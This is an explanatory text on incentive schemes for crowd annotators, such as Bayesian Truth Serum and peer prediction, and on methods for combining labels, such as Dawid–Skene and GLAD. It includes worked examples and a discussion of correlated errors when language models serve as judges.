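Under the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Prelec published in 2004, each worker gives an answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will be distributed. Workers earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted, and they also earn money for an accurate prediction. If workers predict that 5% will report a cat and 20% do, then "cat" is surprisingly common and everyone who reported one earns more. "Surprisingly popular" voting, a method for combining labels, uses the same comparison.

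The reasoning is that people treat their own impression as evidence about what others will see. A worker who sees a cat expects more reports of cats than workers who saw none, so she thinks "cat" is the answer likely to be reported more often than the average prediction. The predictions replace *R*, so the project does not need to know beforehand which answers are popular.

One experiment supports the Bayesian Truth Serum in a setting where people have a reason to lie. In 2012, John and colleagues asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More psychologists admitted to such practices in the group whose survey used the method than in the control group. Few people would falsely confess to misconduct, so the extra admissions were probably honest.

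The method did badly in the counting experiment. When no number was suggested to workers, their average count was off by 7.23, compared with 1.07 for workers who had no bonus at all. The share of workers who found the task difficult also rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Faltings and colleagues blame the complexity of the scheme, which they had already simplified. For a question with ten possible answers, the full version requires ten predictions in addition to the answer.

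The original guarantee also doesn't cover small groups, because it applies only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that a later version works for small groups but pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer without looking at the item. A labelling project with three or five annotators per item would have to choose between these two weaknesses.

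### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule, from 2013, needs no predictions. It uses the fact that annotators usually label many items. Two workers label the same item, and each also labels other items that the partner does not see. For a yes-or-no question, the reward on the shared item is

$$A - \big[\bar{x}\,\bar{y} + (1-\bar{x})(1-\bar{y})\big],$$

where *A* is 1 if their labels match and 0 if they do not, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the shares of "yes" labels that the two workers gave on their other items. The expression in brackets is the chance that they would match if each answered at random with their usual frequency of "yes". Cohen's kappa makes a similar subtraction, but here it determines somebody's pay.

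If both workers label everything "no" without looking, they always match, so *A* is 1, but the subtracted term is also 1 and they earn nothing. Two workers who each mark a random 5% of items "yes", like the pair in the kappa example, also earn nothing on average, because the rule subtracts all their chance agreement. Workers can earn money only if their labels match more often on the same item than on different ones.

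For honest workers, the expected reward simplifies to

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h),$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two workers are right and *h* is the share of items whose true answer is "yes". If both are right 80% of the time and half the items are "yes", each earns 0.18 per item on average. A worker who starts guessing has *p* = 0.5 and earns 0. The reward also shrinks when one answer is rare. With the same accuracy and only 5% of items "yes", it falls to 0.034, so the project has to scale up its payments to make careful work worthwhile.

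Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium of this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. For the proof, they assume that every worker who tries is right more than half the time, and they suggest testing workers on sample tasks beforehand to ensure this.

When that assumption fails, the rule rewards workers for making the same mistakes. If both workers are right only 20% of the time because they misunderstand the question in the same way, the two negative factors multiply to a positive number and each worker earns 0.18, the same as in the accurate pair. An accurate worker whose partner is right 20% of the time loses 0.18 per item and would gain 0.18 by reversing every answer. Testing workers beforehand can identify those who are generally wrong, but not the items that mislead otherwise reliable workers. On such an item, a worker who expects 60% of her colleagues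 to be misled still earns more by giving their wrong answer.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that trusted annotators can rule out equilibria in which everyone is lazy. Honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted person who answers honestly and is right more than half the time. The project does not need to know who these people are. But this result also assumes that workers who try are usually right.

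Computer simulations offer some support for the rule. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, cite a study that simulated a population in which better-paid strategies spread. Rules that compare answers across several tasks kept that population away from equilibria in which reports carry no information. However, real workers may not follow the payments exactly, as the simulated ones do.

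### When everyone gives the same empty answer

An *uninformative equilibrium* is one in which nobody's report depends on what they saw. Waggoner and Chen prove that every payment rule with a finite number of possible answers has one. Suppose the workers never look at the items and choose answers only to maximise their pay. This is a game with finitely many moves, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly one in which people choose at random. It remains an equilibrium when workers can look at the items, because looking doesn't help a worker earn more if everyone else ignores what they see. A designer therefore cannot remove the uninformative equilibrium, but can make it unprofitable, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do.

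In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested experimentally whether people find these equilibria, using a game about Halloween. A group of children visits one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. At one house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and at the other, 70% are M&M's. Each player secretly receives one sweet from the chosen house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player by comparing the players' claims, without checking the sweets.

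The researchers recruited American workers from Amazon's marketplace, and 1,988 of them played 861 games. Groups of three or four played the same game for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to one another, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. Another set of players played alone and received 90 cents per round whatever they claimed.

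| Payment rule | Pay per round if all make the same claim | Average pay per round if all are honest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 1.50 or 1.20 | 0.91 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | 1.50 | 0.98 | 36% of games settled on everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.90 | No game settled on honesty, and over half the players made nearly random claims |
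| Unanimous claims pay very little | 0.15 | 0.50 | Under 2% of games became unanimous, and none settled on honesty |
| Constant pay, playing alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the rule that paid most for M&M's, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, but players learned to coordinate without speaking. They averaged $1.13 per round, more than the $0.91 they would have earned by being honest.

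The rule that paid the same for either sweet shows entrenchment most clearly. Players received gummy bears slightly more often, 55% of the time, and almost every player who began honestly and later switched to a fixed claim chose gummy bears. In a survey afterwards, players said they had settled on gummy bears after realising that others were more likely to have received them. The reward turned a 55% majority into unanimity in over a third of the games, and the claims in those games gave no information about which house the children had visited.

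The two more complicated rules prevented most of this coordination, but only 20% of players were honest throughout under the rule that made unanimity unstable, and only 16% under the rule that made it pay badly. Removing the profitable lie evidently did not make honesty an obvious choice, perhaps because players found the payment tables hard to work out.

The constant-pay group is an imperfect comparison because its members played alone and never saw other people's claims, so their honesty may be partly due to isolation as well as to the payments. The game also differs from labelling in that players know at a glance which sweet they have, so telling the truth takes no effort, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Faltings and colleagues object that labelling workers rarely face the same small group round after round. Gao and colleagues draw a suitably limited conclusion,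 that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as little effort as strategic behaviour, and suits tasks where honest work takes much more effort. On such tasks, a worker on constant pay who has to read a long document could save effort by not reading it.

### Annotators who see the world differently

Most payment rules also assume that annotators perceive items similarly. Radanovic and Faltings (2015) prove in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* that no rule can always make honesty the strictly best choice when annotators differ in how they form their opinions and in what they believe about others.

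A simplified version of the argument uses two annotators, Ann and Ben, who label comments as "rude" or "abusive". Both labels are equally common. Ann believes that other people use the two words as she does, while Ben believes that others call abusive what he calls rude, and vice versa. Ann judges a comment abusive and Ben judges it rude, so both expect their colleagues to answer "abusive", with the same probability. Because the payment depends only on the reports, each possible report has the same expected payment for Ann as for Ben. If "abusive" is the most profitable report for Ann, it is also the most profitable for Ben, whose honest answer is "rude". No choice of payments can therefore make both of them strictly prefer to answer honestly.

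Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule avoids this result by excluding people like Ben. It assumes that there are two possible answers and that every worker is right more than half the time, so nobody has reason to expect others to see things the opposite way round. Radanovic and Faltings offer a weaker alternative for questions with more answers. Their rule rewards annotators for always giving the same report when they have formed the same opinion, which honest people do, but so does someone who always swaps two labels.

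Waggoner and Chen prove a related result about expertise. Suppose one annotator knows something that the others do not, and the others would give the same answers whether or not it is true. Her knowledge doesn't help her predict their answers, so the same answer is most profitable for her whatever she knows. A payment rule could make it strictly more profitable for her to report what she knows only if its designer already knew how information was spread among the annotators. The one annotator in five who understands a slang phrase is in this position. Paying her a constant amount would let her tell the truth without losing money, but would not reward her for it.

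Agarwal and colleagues partly accommodate differences between annotators. They group annotators by how they label and pay for combinations of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, even when the answers differ. In their example of students grading one another's essays, some students grade accurately, some give only A's and E's, and some give good grades to bad essays and bad grades to good ones. The learned rule might reward an A from an extreme grader when an accurate grader gives the same essay a B, or when a contrarian gives it an E.

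The calculation compares how often two annotators give a particular pair of answers with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose one annotator answers "yes" on 50% of items and another on 30%. By chance, both would say "yes" on 15% of items. If both actually say it on 20%, that pair of answers is more common than expected and earns a reward. The first annotator then says "yes" and the second "no" on 30% of items. This pair is more frequent, but it earns nothing because chance would produce it on 35% of items.

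This payment rule is the most favourable to a minority with a consistent view, because its members can be paid without adopting the majority's labels, as long as their own labels vary predictably with other people's. The method needs enough labels to identify the groups of annotators, and its guarantee of honesty is only approximate. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on eight real datasets, a fairly small number of groups was enough to keep the error from grouping small. The method does not determine which group is right, and it does not reward knowledge that is not reflected in anyone else's answers.

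### Choices for a labelling project

A project can reduce copying by hiding other people's votes until everyone has answered. In the counting experiment, one sentence about a false average raised the error from 1.07 to 5.63 among workers with no bonus for agreement. A visible tally could therefore mislead people even if matching it earned them nothing. When matching also pays, workers can see from the tally which answer to give. The original Peer Truth Serum has this problem because it relies on public figures about earlier answers. The version by Radanovic and colleagues can keep the figures private, because workers do not need to know *R* to see that honesty pays.

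Hiding partners' identities also helps. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers do not know whose answers will determine their pay, and the ESP game pairs players at random for a similar reason. But neither precaution removes expectations that workers already share. For example, workers who all expect a requester to dislike swearing can coordinate on that expectation without seeing any votes.

The form of payment also matters. On Amazon's marketplace, a requester can refuse to pay for work, and workers with too many refusals can lose access to tasks. Faltings and colleagues recommend refusing payment only in extreme cases and using bonuses otherwise. If answering honestly takes little effort, a constant payment may work better than rewarding agreement, as it did in the Halloween game.

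Checking some answers against the truth would address the weakness that all these rules share. Waggoner and Chen list verifying a small share of answers as one of the usual ways to discourage uninformative agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that doing enough random checks to motivate workers wastes a great deal of effort. People running a project might still check items on which they suspect annotators share an error.

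A more ambitious proposal would pay extra for minority answers that prove correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 cent, or 5 cents if fewer than a quarter of annotators gave it. The worker who recognised the fox would then have a reason to say so. The rule also encourages gambling, because a worker who thinks an unpopular answer has a 30% chance of being right would expect to earn 1.5 cents from it and at most 0.7 cents from the popular one. Annotators would give more minority answers, but would not necessarily believe them.

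Such a bonus also requires the correct answer to become known later. A project could pay it for a medical diagnosis that a biopsy confirms, or for a forecast once the event has happened, but not for a label on the Fox News tweet.

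## Estimating each annotator's reliability from the labels alone

A project may want to give more weight to the votes of its more reliable annotators. But measuring reliability takes correct labels, which the project doesn't have and is using the votes to estimate.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each observer's error rates and the true answers together. They worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available to check them against. Researchers now apply the same method to crowd workers and panels of language models.

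### A hidden truth and a table of errors

In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has one true class that nobody sees, and each annotator has a *confusion matrix*. This table gives, for each true class, the probability that the annotator reports each label. The debate judges in Riley's example all have the same one:

| Better team | Judge chooses Harvard | Judge chooses the inmates |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 40% | 60% |
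| The inmates | 10% | 90% |

The model assumes that these probabilities are the same for every item in a class and that annotators' errors are independent once the true class is known.

The *likelihood* is the probability that annotators with particular confusion matrices would produce exactly the labels in the dataset:

$$L = \prod_{j}\sum_{k} d_k \prod_{i} \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}.$$

Here *d* is the share of items in class *k*, *x* is the label that annotator *i* gave item *j*, and π is the entry in that annotator's confusion matrix for giving this label when the true class is *k*. The formula sums over all the classes an item might belong to, because its true class is unknown. The best estimates are those that maximize *L*.

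No simple formula gives these estimates directly, so Dawid and Skene used a procedure called *expectation-maximization*, which they describe as "slow but sure". In its usual form it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each confusion matrix by counting. If an annotator marked 80 of the 100 provisionally abusive comments as abusive, that entry is 80%. The share of items in each class comes from the same count.
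3. Use these estimates to recalculate how probable each class is for each item. The probability of class *k* is proportional to the class's share multiplied by the matching entries from the annotators' confusion matrices.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. A comment that is 80% likely to be abusive now counts as 0.8 of an abusive comment and 0.2 of a harmless one. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

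No round of the loop lowers the likelihood, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the loop can settle on estimates with a higher likelihood than any similar ones and a lower likelihood than a very different set. The result can therefore depend on the starting point.

Extreme estimates can also perpetuate themselves. If an annotator's estimated accuracy reaches 100%, her label becomes the provisional truth on every item she labels, so her next estimate is 100% again. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) prevents this by keeping every estimate slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

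Another remedy is to add imaginary labels to each annotator's record, which Muhammadi and colleagues explain as a way of expressing prior knowledge. If a project adds ten imaginary labels, seven of them correct, a newcomer who matches the provisional truth on all of her first five items gets a rating of 12/15, or 80%, instead of 100%. The documentation for Stan, a language for statistical modelling, suggests settings that amount to five correct imaginary labels and one wrong one per class when there are two classes. Imaginary labels protect annotators who have labelled few items from extreme ratings, but they have little effect on the ratings of those who have labelled thousands.

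### When one vote outweighs two

With two equally common answers and one reliability *p* per annotator, step 3 reduces to a weighted vote. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of an answer are multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*) for each annotator who gives it and divided by the same quantity for each who gives the other answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has the weight

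$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, marks a comment as abusive, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, mark it as harmless. The first vote has a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The other two have weights of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%, that the comment is abusive.

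The weighted vote always follows the best annotator and is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote among the three would be right only 79% of the time. An annotator who is right 50% of the time gets zero weight. One who is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, so her vote for one label counts as evidence for the other.

A full confusion matrix gives different weights to different answers from the same person. In the debate example, a vote for Harvard has a weight of log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, because judges seldom choose Harvard when the inmates are better. A vote for the inmates has a weight of only log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, so one vote for Harvard outweighs two for the inmates. Weighting the votes this way picks the right winner 76% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote.

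The method needs more evidence to assign a rare class. If only 5% of comments are abusive, the calculation starts at log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and a single "abusive" vote from the 90% annotator raises the probability of abuse to just 32%. This is correct if 5% is the true share, but the method estimates that share from the same annotators, who may be missing most of the abuse.

### When the majority sets the standard

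Suppose ten annotators label 100 comments. Thirty of them contain a slang phrase that seven annotators consider harmless and three recognise as an insult. All ten annotators agree on the other 70 comments.

The first provisional labels come from majority vote, so they match the seven annotators' labels on every comment. Measured against them, each of the seven is 100% accurate, or 99% with a cap, and each of the three is 70% accurate. Each of the seven therefore gets a weight of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, and each of the three gets log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. On the 30 disputed comments, the seven have a total weight of 32.2 and the three have 2.5, so the recalculated labels don't change and the loop stops.

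A new comment goes to four of these annotators. One member of the larger group marks it harmless, and three members of the smaller group mark it abusive. A plain vote would give "abusive", three to one. The weighted vote gives "harmless", with an estimated probability of 89%, because the single "harmless" vote has a weight of 4.6 and the three "abusive" votes have a combined weight of 2.5. This would happen even if the comment contained no slang and all ten annotators were equally good at judging it.

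When a majority is consistent, the method scores dissenters against its labels. The seven start with 70% of the voting weight and end with 93%, although nobody has produced any evidence about what the phrase means. The method entrenches the majority's view by rewarding agreement with influence rather than pay.

Starting the loop from different labels would not reliably help. If it starts from the smaller group's labels, it rates the three at 99% and the seven at 70%. This solution is also stable, because the three's combined weight on the disputed comments is 13.8 and the seven's is 5.9. But the majority's solution has a likelihood more than 10¹⁰⁰ times higher, because it treats only three people as unreliable instead of seven, and the calculation contains no information about slang that could offset this.

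Using separate reliability figures for each class reduces the damage but does not remove it. If half of the 70 undisputed comments are abusive, the smaller group appears to recognise all the abuse but mark 46% of harmless comments as abusive. Its "harmless" votes keep a high weight, but each "abusive" vote has a weight of only 0.76, so the group loses influence on the label where it knows more than the others.

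The independence assumption fails here. If three annotators each mislabeled 30% of comments independently, all three would be wrong together on about 3 comments in 100, but judged by the majority's labels, they are wrong together on 30. This pattern is easy to see in a table of pairwise agreement, and some later models allow for such dependence between annotators, but the basic loop doesn't check for it.

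Some methods adopt the majority as the standard on purpose. CrowdSense, from Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds*, tries to predict what an entire crowd would say while paying for as few votes as possible. It rates an annotator by

$$Q = \frac{a + K}{c + 2K},$$

where *c* is the number of labels she has given, *a* is the number that matched the weighted vote, and *K* pulls the ratings of people with few labels towards one half. With *K* = 10, somebody who matched on 14 of 20 items gets 24/40, or 60%. For each new item, CrowdSense asks the two highest-rated annotators and one chosen at random, then adds others in order of rating if the result is still uncertain. People who often disagree are therefore seldom asked. This is reasonable for predicting how most viewers will rate a film, one of the tasks on which Ertekin and colleagues tested it. Since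 they measured accuracy as agreement with the whole crowd's majority, their results do not show how often that majority was right.

### What agreement rates can identify

It may seem surprising that labels alone could ever show that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The information comes from how often each pair agrees. With two possible answers and independent errors, annotators *a* and *b* agree at a rate *A* that satisfies

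$$2A_{ab} - 1 = (2p_a - 1)(2p_b - 1).$$

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three annotators give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

$$(2p_a-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{ab}-1)(2A_{ac}-1)}{2A_{bc}-1}.$$

In the example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the others agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so *p* is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this calculation to give the loop a good starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a more general result for full confusion matrices, where three annotators are again enough if they label enough of the same items and each responds differently enough to different classes.

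But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which gives *p* = 0.1. The three annotators could instead be right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, with every true label reversed. Every possible set of votes would be exactly as likely as before, so more data cannot show which version is true. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*.

To choose between the two versions, the method has to assume that annotators are usually right. Gao and Zhou assume that their average reliability is above one half. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a stronger assumption, that every annotator gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. They also mention the option of trusting one person known to be better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the model to estimate when language-model judges are likely to be wrong, chooses the version that agrees more with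 the majority votes. This method can overrule the majority on individual items, but the majority determines which way round the labels go.

An average accuracy above one half is not always enough. The debate judges are right 65% of the time, yet they mostly choose the inmates whichever team is better. Zhang and colleagues' method matches each estimated column of probabilities to a class by finding the label that annotators report most often. For these judges, it would match both columns to the inmates.

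Shared errors can make the agreement formula's estimates badly wrong. Suppose the two 60% annotators make most of their mistakes together, so that they agree with each other on 90% of items instead of 52%. They are no more accurate than before and still agree with the best annotator 58% of the time, but the formula now estimates their accuracy at 95% each and the best annotator's at 59%. It treats their agreement as evidence of skill because the model attributes all agreement beyond chance to both annotators knowing the answer.

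### Accuracy guarantees and their conditions

When the assumptions hold, the method performs well in theory. Gao and Zhou analyse the version with two answers and one reliability per annotator. With capped estimates and a suitable starting point, the error rate is, with high probability, no more than

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (2p_i-1)^2\Big).$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time adds 0.64 to the sum, as much as sixteen annotators who are right 60% of the time. An annotator who guesses at random adds nothing. Gao and Zhou also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better under the same model.

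The guarantee requires many more items than annotators. For *n* annotators and *m* items, *m* must be at least *n*² log *m*, or about 650 items for ten annotators. The two classes must not be equally common, because the procedure for choosing the starting point fails if they are. The average reliability must also be slightly above one half. Under these conditions, every estimated reliability is within 2√(log *m*/*m*) of the true one, which is about 6 percentage points for 10,000 items.

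Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes. They divide the annotators into three groups, compare the groups' labels to get rough confusion matrices, and then run the loop. With enough annotators and items, a single round labels every item correctly with high probability. Within each group, annotators must on average give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, though individual annotators may be worse than chance. Some annotators must also be able to tell each pair of classes apart.

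Estimating reliability improves most on majority vote when a few experts are hidden among many people who guess. Suppose 100 of 10,000 annotators are always right and the rest choose at random between two labels. The guessers' votes typically favour one label by about 100, enough to cancel the experts' votes, so the majority is wrong on about 16% of items. If the experts become much rarer, majority vote approaches a coin toss. The Dawid–Skene method can find the experts because they agree with one another far more than guessers do. For the same reason, it would rate 100 people who shared a false belief as reliable.

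Gao and Zhou give an example in which majority vote wins. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other type, and the other half have the opposite expertise. Suppose 9,900 items are of the first type and 100 of the second. The first group gets an overall rating of about 80% and a weight of 1.37. The second group guesses on most items, so it gets 50.3% and a weight of 0.01. On the 100 rare items, the method therefore relies almost entirely on annotators who are guessing. A plain vote does better, because the average annotator is right 65% of the time on both types. The second group loses its influence because its specialty is rare in the dataset, not because its members are dishonest or careless.

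### Allowing for difficult items

The basic model treats all items in a class as equally hard. GLAD, introduced by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds a difficulty for each item. The probability that an annotator with ability α labels an item correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}},$$

where β is high for easy items and close to 0 for hard ones. Somebody with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5 and 60% of the time when it is 0.2. The product αβ is also the weight of that person's vote, so everyone's vote counts for less on a hard item. A negative ability describes somebody who tends to give the opposite of the right answer, and the method reverses those votes.

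Whitehill and colleagues compared three methods in a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good annotators were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but it was probably the reverse, since majority vote would hardly ever be wrong if almost all the annotators were good.

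They also asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. A genuine smile engages a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority vote matched them on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. The task was hard. The experts found only 58 genuine smiles, so answering "not genuine" every time would have matched them on 64%.

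GLAD could penalize the three annotators who knew the slang phrase somewhat less, because it can treat the 30 disputed comments as hard, and a mistake on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one. But it cannot represent an item that misleads most people. It gives anyone with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item is, while the true chance is 30% on a comment that misleads seven out of ten competent annotators.

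GLAD also gives each annotator a single ability score for all classes. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GLAD suits data in which some items are inherently harder than others, while Dawid–Skene suits annotators who mistake one class for another more often than the reverse, as the debate judges do.

### Results on real data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with known answers. The table shows the percentage of items each method labelled wrongly. Dawid–Skene started from majority vote.

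| Task | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.07 | 11.11 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 164 | 10.31 | 7.12 |
| Quality of documents | 19,033 | 762 | 34.86 | 30.02 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.58 | 16.66 |
| Relevance of web search results | 2,665 | 177 | 26.93 | 15.74 |

Dawid–Skene made fewer mistakes than majority vote on all five datasets, and fewer than half as many on the bird dataset. But the bird dataset is small, and the difference is only 14 images. Ibrahim and colleagues report a majority-vote error of 21.29% on the same dataset, and by their figures the difference would be 10 images. Zhang and colleagues' more elaborate starting point changed the error by about one percentage point at most, so starting from majority vote did no visible harm on these tasks.

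Simpler related methods did much worse. One that Zhang and colleagues call KOS had an error rate of 39.75% on the sentence task, nearly four times that of majority vote, and 51.96% on the documents. They suggest that real data did not meet KOS's idealised assumptions. Estimating annotators' reliability can therefore produce more errors than taking a majority vote.

The gains are smaller when annotators mark words in running text. Ibrahim and colleagues report F1 scores for three such tasks. F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of all the words to be found that annotators' combined labels identify. Dawid–Skene and majority vote both scored 0.22 on parts of speech. Dawid–Skene scored higher on names (0.71 to 0.68) and biomedical information (0.66 to 0.60), where it found more of the right words but also marked more wrong ones. The basic model ignores the dependence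 between neighbouring words.

With language models as annotators, the advantage can disappear. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models answer 1,000 questions from each of three collections about how short texts relate to each other. Dawid–Skene was less accurate than majority vote on the first collection (70.7% against 72.0%), about equal on the second (77.6% against 77.7%) and slightly better on the third (89.5% against 88.7%). All nine models were wrong on 51 questions in the first collection, and no set of weights can recover an answer that none of them gave. The answers treated as correct were majority votes from 100 people per question, so a model that disagreed with most people for a good reason would count as wrong.

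Weighting models by their estimated reliability also helps little when they are all fairly good. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines eleven language models by plain majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which voting beat both Dawid–Skene and GLAD for groups of 10 to 20 good annotators, because the more complex methods fitted noise in the labels.

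Ahn (2026) explains in *AGORA* that the number of items matters too. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 entries. One common test for language-model judges has only 360 chatbot replies, an average of about 14 observations per entry. Ahn's alternative model uses the order of the scale, so it has only one reliability and four thresholds between neighbouring scores to estimate for each judge. Ahn proves that, under this model, weighting the judges is more accurate than a plain average once there are enough items, and that fewer items are needed when a plain average loses more accuracy, as it does when judges differ widely in reliability. The proof assumes, as Dawid and Skene did, that the judges' errors are independent given the truth.

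Differences between annotators can be large even among professionals. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied doctors who graded eye photographs for diabetic damage on a five-level scale. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who graded the same photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between doctors, which reliability estimates can use. Guan and colleagues got better results by training a classifier to predict each doctor's grades separately than by training it on labels corrected with estimated reliabilities.

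*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid–Skene or GLAD when agreement between models is low (kappa below 0.4). This makes sense if some models are worse than others, but not if two groups of models interpret the question differently.

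## Combining labels when annotators share errors or fall into groups

When annotators share a misconception, Dawid–Skene can rate them as accurate because they agree with each other. Recruiting more people who hold the misconception adds votes without adding evidence. A project whose annotators share errors needs to know how much evidence their votes provide, and may need a way to combine them that does not simply follow the largest group.

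### The effective number of votes

Score each annotator 1 on an item they get wrong and 0 on an item they get right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two annotators' scores. If *n* annotators have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation, the share of them who are wrong on an item has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n},$$

where σ² is the variance of one annotator's score. A group of *m* independent annotators would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

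$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges with ρ = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. A hundred count as 2.46, and adding more judges can never raise the count above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

Kohli applied the formula to the nine language models described in the previous section, which came from seven developers. On the first collection of questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models would have given the equivalent of 1.96. The majority vote was 72% accurate, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

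Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in Kohli's simulation, which allowed for three levels of difficulty because everyone does worse on hard questions. But the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so questions that confuse only models counted as easy. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same collections. This is probably too high, because the simulation drew each answer from a common pool, which removed any tendency of particular people to make the same errors.

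The formula can also give the same result for two groups of models whose majority votes differ greatly in accuracy. For example, suppose each group has three models that answer four equally common types of question. In the first group, all three models are wrong on the first type, and a different model is wrong alone on each of the others. In the second, all three are right on the first type, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, so the formula gives three full votes. Yet the majority is right 75% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second.

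*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group is wrong at once. That rate sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any vote. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure.

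### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

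Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence of shared errors, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract independent annotators too. Comparing some pairs of models with others avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and that pairs of accurate models did too, even after adjusting for shared developers and designs. Replacing weak judges with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike.

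Shared errors distort grading as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong.

Later measurements also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, so the three forecasts together are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. It cites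 correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because two people who independently give a 60% chance to something that doesn't happen have made the same error.

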